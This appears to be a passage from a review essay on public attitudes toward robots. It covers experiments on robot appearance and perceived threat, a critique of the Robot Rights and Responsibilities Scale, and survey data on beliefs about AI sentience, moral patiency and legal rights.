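The researchers used photographs of nine robots. Three were plainly mechanical, including a modular snake and a four-legged explorer used at the Fukushima nuclear plant. Three were humanoids, with a head and limbs but visible machinery, and three were androids. In a pilot study, 24 people rated how much each robot resembled a human figure, from 1 to 7. The average ratings were 1.10 for the mechanical robots, 3.76 for the humanoids and 6.51 for the androids. Each of the 182 participants in the first main study saw one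 type of robot, while those in the second saw all three.

Androids raised the most concern about damage to humans in both studies, followed by humanoids and then mechanical robots. In the first study, the robot's appearance accounted for this concern, rather than how much mind or human nature people attributed to it. In the second, participants also rated how far each type undermined the distinction between humans and machines, and these ratings statistically explained the link between appearance and perceived damage. This explanation has the same weakness as Mays's result for identity threat, since undermining that distinction is close in meaning to damaging human identity. The effect of appearance doesn't depend on this explanation.

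These pictures covered almost the whole scale from machine to human, so any effect of appearance had a very good chance of showing. Finding no effect of human-likeness would count strongly against the theory only if the more human-like robot could be mistaken for a person. The outcome also differed, since a person could well be concerned that androids would harm humanity without being afraid of robots, or the reverse.

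Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, found that appearance mattered only in combination with ability. They showed 311 people in the United States a four-minute documentary-style video with a one-minute interview of either Geminoid HI-2, an android copy of the engineer who built it, or NAO, a humanoid that is plainly a robot. In half the videos, the robot and the narrator said the new robots could outperform humans at weight-lifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. In the other half, they said only that the robots could do these things.

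When the robots were said to outperform humans, participants who saw the android rated robots as a greater threat to jobs and safety, and to human identity, than those who saw NAO did. They were also less willing to support robotics research. Without the claim of superiority, perceived threat did not differ significantly between the two groups. This agrees with Mays's finding on appearance, so the two experiments conflict less than they first seem to. Status is also distinct from ability, since a robot can outrank someone without being better than that person at anything.

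The questions about threat concerned robots in general, not just the one in the video, so a short film can shift a general attitude. This makes it harder to attribute Mays's null result to the inability of one robot to change how people feel about all robots. The claim was fairly prominent in the videos, though, since both the robot and a narrator made it. Yogeeswaran and colleagues also used only one robot of each kind, so something other than human-likeness, such as Geminoid's resemblance to a particular adult man, might have contributed. Ferrari and colleagues reduced this risk by using three.

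### Status, gender and described abilities

Status may be hard to convey in an online study. In the dissertation *Robot status* (Li, 2016), people read high or low status from how a robotic footstool moved, but a humanoid robot lecturer's job title did not convey status. If participants don't feel that a robot outranks them, comparing a robot boss with a robot subordinate is a weak test of the effect of status.

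*Whose Job Is It Anyway* describes a more immersive experiment on rank, in which 292 students worked on a task with a subordinate, peer or supervisor that was a human, a human-like robot or a machine-like robot. A hidden operator controlled the robots in the room and spoke for them, so they seemed autonomous. The students kept more of the responsibility for the task when they worked with the machine-like robot, especially when it was their subordinate. Neither humanization nor robophobia captures this effect of appearance and rank on how people share work.

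Robot gender, too, may affect some judgments and not others. Grassini and colleagues (2026) found that people thought robots with masculine bodies were better suited to stereotypically masculine tasks than robots with feminine bodies, but found no such effect for feminine tasks. They also found that people saw a robot as more human-like when its gendered appearance matched the gender stereotypes associated with its personality. An experiment that averages across personalities and measures fear in general could miss both effects.

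A robot's described abilities can affect how people react to it even when its body doesn't. *Mind reading machines* reports two preregistered experiments, with 335 and 536 participants, who read short descriptions of robots and found those that detect thoughts eerier than those that detect emotions. Personality, measured on six dimensions, made little difference to this result, although conscientiousness unexpectedly affected how people responded. Mays varied appearance, gender and rank, so we can't tell from her results whether people's traits would also outweigh a robot's abilities.

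A robot's abilities also affect beliefs about agency, which were among the strongest predictors of robophobia. In three experiments with 920 people, *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) found that participants who saw robots as having more agency considered agency less important to being human. Ferrari and colleagues mention a similar suggestion, that people stop thinking of chess as a typically human skill once machines can play it. Two of the three experiments manipulated how much agency robots seemed to have, so what people learn about a robot can change a belief that Mays counted among the participant's own characteristics.

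## The scale of views on robot rights and responsibilities

Someone can favor a right for a thing without finding it human, as most people do when they accept that a company may own property. But Mays and Cummings counted entitlement to rights as part of humanizing a robot, and Halpern and Katz's human-likeness scale had mixed rights with emotions. In *The Robot Rights and Responsibilities Scale*, Mays, Cummings and Katz (2024) built a questionnaire about what people think robots are entitled to and what robots owe in return.

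### Why ask the public

Mays and colleagues wanted to measure public attitudes toward robot rights because approaches to the subject in philosophy, ethics and law differ so widely. They argue that, without an agreed moral or legal rule, the public's attitudes should be an important part of the discussion. Few studies had examined those attitudes.

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes moral agents, which have responsibilities, from moral patients, which have rights because harm to them matters. In the debate it describes, John Danaher and David Gunkel think people should seriously consider whether current robots must have rights. Mark Coeckelbergh has proposed a "relational turn," suggesting that if people relate to robots as though they had rights, it may be wiser not to ask whether they "really" do. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima, Kim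 and colleagues, 2020) summarizes Joanna Bryson's opposing view that robots are mere tools. She argues that giving robots legal status would shift attention away from people and let humans use machines to shield themselves from liability.

Lawmakers have not settled the question either. In 2017 a draft report for the European Parliament considered making advanced robots "electronic persons". After experts objected, the final version proposed only "a specific legal status" for sufficiently autonomous robots. Supporters say such a status would allow a machine that keeps learning to be held liable itself for damage that nobody could foresee.

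Lawmakers can learn from a survey which rules people would accept. A survey can't establish who is right about robot rights, and majorities have been badly wrong about rights before. In Coeckelbergh's view, robots' standing depends partly on how people relate to them, so a survey might also help show what standing they have. Even then, a person's answer about robots in general is weak evidence of how they would treat one at home.

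### Thirty statements in three parts

Researchers who build a scale by factor analysis start with more statements than they need and usually drop those that fit no group or more than one. Mays and colleagues ended up with 30 statements in three groups. Respondents rate each statement on a seven-point scale. George Mason University's HRI Scale Database, a catalog of questionnaires for research on people and robots, lists all 30 on its page *Robot's Rights and Responsibilities Scale*.

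Nineteen statements are about rights. Some would give robots the rights of citizens, such as voting, serving on juries, being paid and having a legal defense. Several resemble articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, including those on trade unions, leisure, nationality and marriage. Others make sense only for machines, such as the right to control their own source code or to decide when people turn them off. Five statements are about responsibilities, including honesty, non-violence and respect for human life. The last six are about whether it is acceptable to create robots with certain capabilities. Five of these involve outdoing people, for example by jumping higher or thinking faster, and one involves moving like people.

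Mays and colleagues report that the three parts agree with other measures to which they should, in theory, be related. In practice, combining the parts into a single total would mislead. Suppose Ann would give robots no rights, insists that they behave well, and sees no harm in making them strong and fast. Ben would give them every right and also expects them to behave well, but he objects to building robots that outdo people. Ann and Ben could have similar totals even though they disagree about both rights and abilities.

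| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Rights (19 statements) | 1 | 7 |
| Responsibilities (5 statements) | 7 | 7 |
| Capabilities (6 statements) | 7 | 1 |
| Average of the three parts | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Average of all 30 statements | 3.2 | 5.8 |

Averaging the three parts gives Ann and Ben the same score, although they disagree about all 19 rights. Averaging all 30 statements gives them different scores, but only because most of the statements are about rights. Ann's score of 3.2, below the midpoint of 4, makes her look mildly hostile to robots in general. Nobody could tell from the two scores that she and Ben demand exactly the same conduct.

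People like Ann are probably common. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) cite the scale study as evidence of broad public support for giving AI systems responsibilities. They also surveyed US adults, asking them to suppose that an AI system has experiences of its own. 85% agreed that it should have a responsibility to treat all other beings well, but only 36% would let it have some civil and political rights.

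### Problems with the scale

The HRI Scale Database rates the scale at 85% because it passed 11 of 13 checks. The rating gives every check equal weight, so it understates how much the two failures matter.

One criticism in the database is that the final statements don't capture the construct as its authors defined it. The database gives no reason, but it quotes their aim of assessing "attitudes related to robot rights entitlement", and 11 of the 30 statements are about robots' responsibilities or capabilities instead. Responsibilities are what robots owe others, but a broader definition could easily include them, since they are half of the scale's name. The capability statements are harder to defend because they are about what engineers may build. Approving of a forklift that can lift more than any person doesn't imply a view on what we owe it. Given what Yogeeswaran and colleagues found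 about robots that outperform humans, the capability statements may measure how threatened people feel more than what they think robots are entitled to.

The other check the study failed was for sample size, as it had fewer than ten respondents for each statement in the initial set. Factor analysis works from the correlations between all pairs of statements, and even the final 30 make 435 pairs. In a small sample, some of these correlations will be high or low by chance, so a statement may end up in the wrong group or be dropped from the questionnaire. Ten to one is only a rule of thumb, though, and a clear group with many statements, like the one on rights, can emerge from a fairly small sample.

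The wording of the statements is a problem that surveying more people would not solve. All five responsibility statements begin "Robots have a responsibility to", all six capability statements begin "It is OK to create robots that", and all the rights statements say what robots "should" have or do. People tend to give similar answers to statements that look alike, so the statements may have grouped together partly because of their phrasing. Researchers could test this by swapping the phrasings, for example by asking whether it is OK to create robots that can refuse to be turned off. If that statement still grouped with the rights statements, the scale's division into three parts would be more convincing.

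High reliability would not answer this objection, because repeating phrasing and using more statements both raise reliability. If the statements in a part of the scale correlate at only 0.3 on average, Cronbach's α is 0.68 for five statements but 0.89 for nineteen.

The responsibility statements are also ambiguous. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes James Moor's distinction between machines that are merely built to behave safely, such as a good autopilot, and full ethical agents, which can make moral judgments and justify them. Someone who agrees that robots must respect human life may only want robots to be built to behave safely. Another person may want this just as much but disagree with the statement because they think a robot's makers can have responsibilities but the robot can't.

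The scale's most serious gap is that its rights part has no statement about cruelty. The closest statement is that robots should be able to sue anyone who commits crimes against them. The scale also has no part that directly measures whether people believe robots can feel. One rights statement mentions robots' "internal mental states", but a person who disagrees with it might be rejecting either the right to privacy or the idea that robots have mental states to keep private.

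### Mind, moral care and legal rights

People can judge separately whether a machine has a mind, whether it deserves moral care, and whether it should hold legal rights. We separate these judgments for other things too. Most people think dogs have feelings and deserve care, but nobody proposes letting them vote. A company can sue although it has no feelings, and New Zealand treats the Whanganui River as a legal person.

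Lima and colleagues asked 1,270 American users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, to rate 11 possible rights from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Participants then read a few cards about legal personhood and rated the rights again.

| Right | Before the cards | After the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from cruelty | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Freedom of speech | −0.39 | −0.18 |
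| Copyright | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| Privacy | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| Free choice of occupation | −0.74 | −0.54 |
| Pay | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| Nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 |
| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | −0.55 |
| Entering contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 |
| Life | −0.96 | −0.67 |
| Holding assets | −0.98 | −0.66 |

Protection from cruelty was the only one of the eleven rights that people favored on average, but it is missing from the Robot Rights and Responsibilities Scale. Most of the other ten have a close counterpart there. Researchers who used only the rights part of the scale could therefore find that the public opposes every right they asked about, and miss the protection that people support.

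Even this support depended on the wording. Lima and colleagues randomly gave some participants a version that called the protection a right, and these participants were less favorable by at least 0.39 standard deviations. If a third of participants saw each of the three wordings, and the standard deviation was about 1.3 points, that version would have averaged roughly −0.2, which is slight opposition. Lima and colleagues conclude that people think cruelty to robots is unacceptable but don't see a right as the way to prevent it. The random assignment makes this good evidence that moral care and rights are different judgments. It is less clear that participants cared about the robot itself. Kate Darling, who proposed this protection, drew on Kant's argument that people who are cruel to animals may become cruel to other people, and participants could have had the same worry.

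Participants' opinions changed after they spent an average of 98 seconds reading the cards, which suggests that these opinions aren't very firm. However, every set of cards favored rights, and no group answered twice without reading any. Lima and colleagues doubt that participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because the shift was consistently positive, but such an effect would also produce a consistently positive shift when all the cards favor rights. The comparison between sets of cards is more reliable. Examples of non-human legal persons, such as corporations and the river, raised support by an average of 0.41 points, compared with 0.13 for examples of humans who had lacked rights. Reminding people that some rights don't require a human mind seems to have made the idea less strange.

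Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) report figures for all three judgments in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. For their AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, they questioned nationally representative samples of US adults in 2021 and 2023, defining sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. In the main 2023 survey, 19% thought that some existing robots or AIs were sentient, 42% thought none were and 39% weren't sure. While 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, only 38% supported legal rights for them, so at least 33% agreed that they deserve respect without supporting legal rights for them.

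People can also care morally about AIs without being certain that they have minds. In a separate 2023 sample, 56% said that robots and AIs in general deserve respect. If people in the two samples held similar views, at least 37% of adults believed this without being convinced that any AI was sentient. Some of them may have been cautious, since so many weren't sure. The AIMS scale for these questions also had no neutral midpoint, only a separate "no opinion" option, so its percentages probably include some people who would have chosen the middle of Lima and colleagues' scale.

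Jaime Banks and Nicholas Bowman have built a questionnaire specifically about moral patiency, which they define as the extent to which robots warrant moral consideration. The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)* lists its 18 statements, three each on care, fairness, authority, loyalty, purity and liberty. The statements are about one particular robot, so researchers can use them to compare robots, whereas the statements by Mays and colleagues are about robots in general. The database rates this scale at 92%, one more passed check than the scale by Mays and colleagues, and marks its statements as fitting its definition.

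That verdict seems a little generous. One statement is that the robot should be obeyed, but people can obey something without owing it anything, as drivers do with traffic lights. Other statements would give the robot advocates for equal rights or free it from control by others, so the scale mixes rights with care when it might have kept them apart. It also has no statement on whether the robot can feel. To study how the three judgments are related, a researcher would need to add a measure of perceived mind to either questionnaire.

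Such a measure would probably not duplicate the others. *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* reports a factor analysis of eight existing measures in which mind perception and practical consideration were separate dimensions.

Research on moral care also bears on Mays's finding that a robot's features matter less than people's traits. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), 1,163 people judged descriptions of AIs that varied on 11 features. Every feature made harming the AI seem more wrong, and a human-like physical body and prosocial behavior, such as cooperating and recognizing emotions, had the largest effects. But *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies* reports that moral patiency was largely the same for human-like, animal-like and machine-like robots. The difference may come from the method, because a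 list of features draws attention to each one, while a person looking at a robot may hardly think about its shape when deciding how to treat it.

### Estimates of when AI will have experiences

The AIMS question about sentience offered only "yes", "no" and "not sure". Dreksler and colleagues instead asked for probabilities in a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Mays, listed under the University of Vermont, is a co-author and helped design the survey. Katz was not involved. The survey defined subjective experience as having experiences, such as sights, sounds, pleasure or pain, from one's own point of view. The table gives the median estimates.

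| Chance that an AI system has subjective experience | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Already in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

Both groups thought it unlikely that AI had experiences in 2024 and more likely than not that it would by the end of the century. The public's median estimate of 5% for 2024 is compatible with the 19% who said "yes" in AIMS, because a median doesn't show how high the top estimates are, and a quarter of the public put the chance at 25% or more. Only 6% of the invited researchers took part, but the invitation didn't reveal that the survey was about experience, so a special interest in machine minds is unlikely to explain who replied.

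The public and researchers differed more on what a machine could do without a mind. Among the public, 68% thought an AI would need subjective experience to be as good a therapist as a skilled human, compared with 43% of researchers. The figures for being a fair judge were 61% and 33%. This may help explain why the therapist fitted neither factor in the 2019 survey.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. Of the public, 22% agreed for AI without subjective experience, 43% for AI with it, and 91% for animals. Believing that a machine has experiences therefore seems to make a large difference to whether people would protect its welfare, which is a good reason to measure that belief alongside views on rights. The higher figure for animals suggests that other things matter to people too. Some respondents may not have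 accepted the premise that a machine could have experiences. Others may have pictured a machine that sees but feels no pain, which the survey's definition allows, or may care more about living things.
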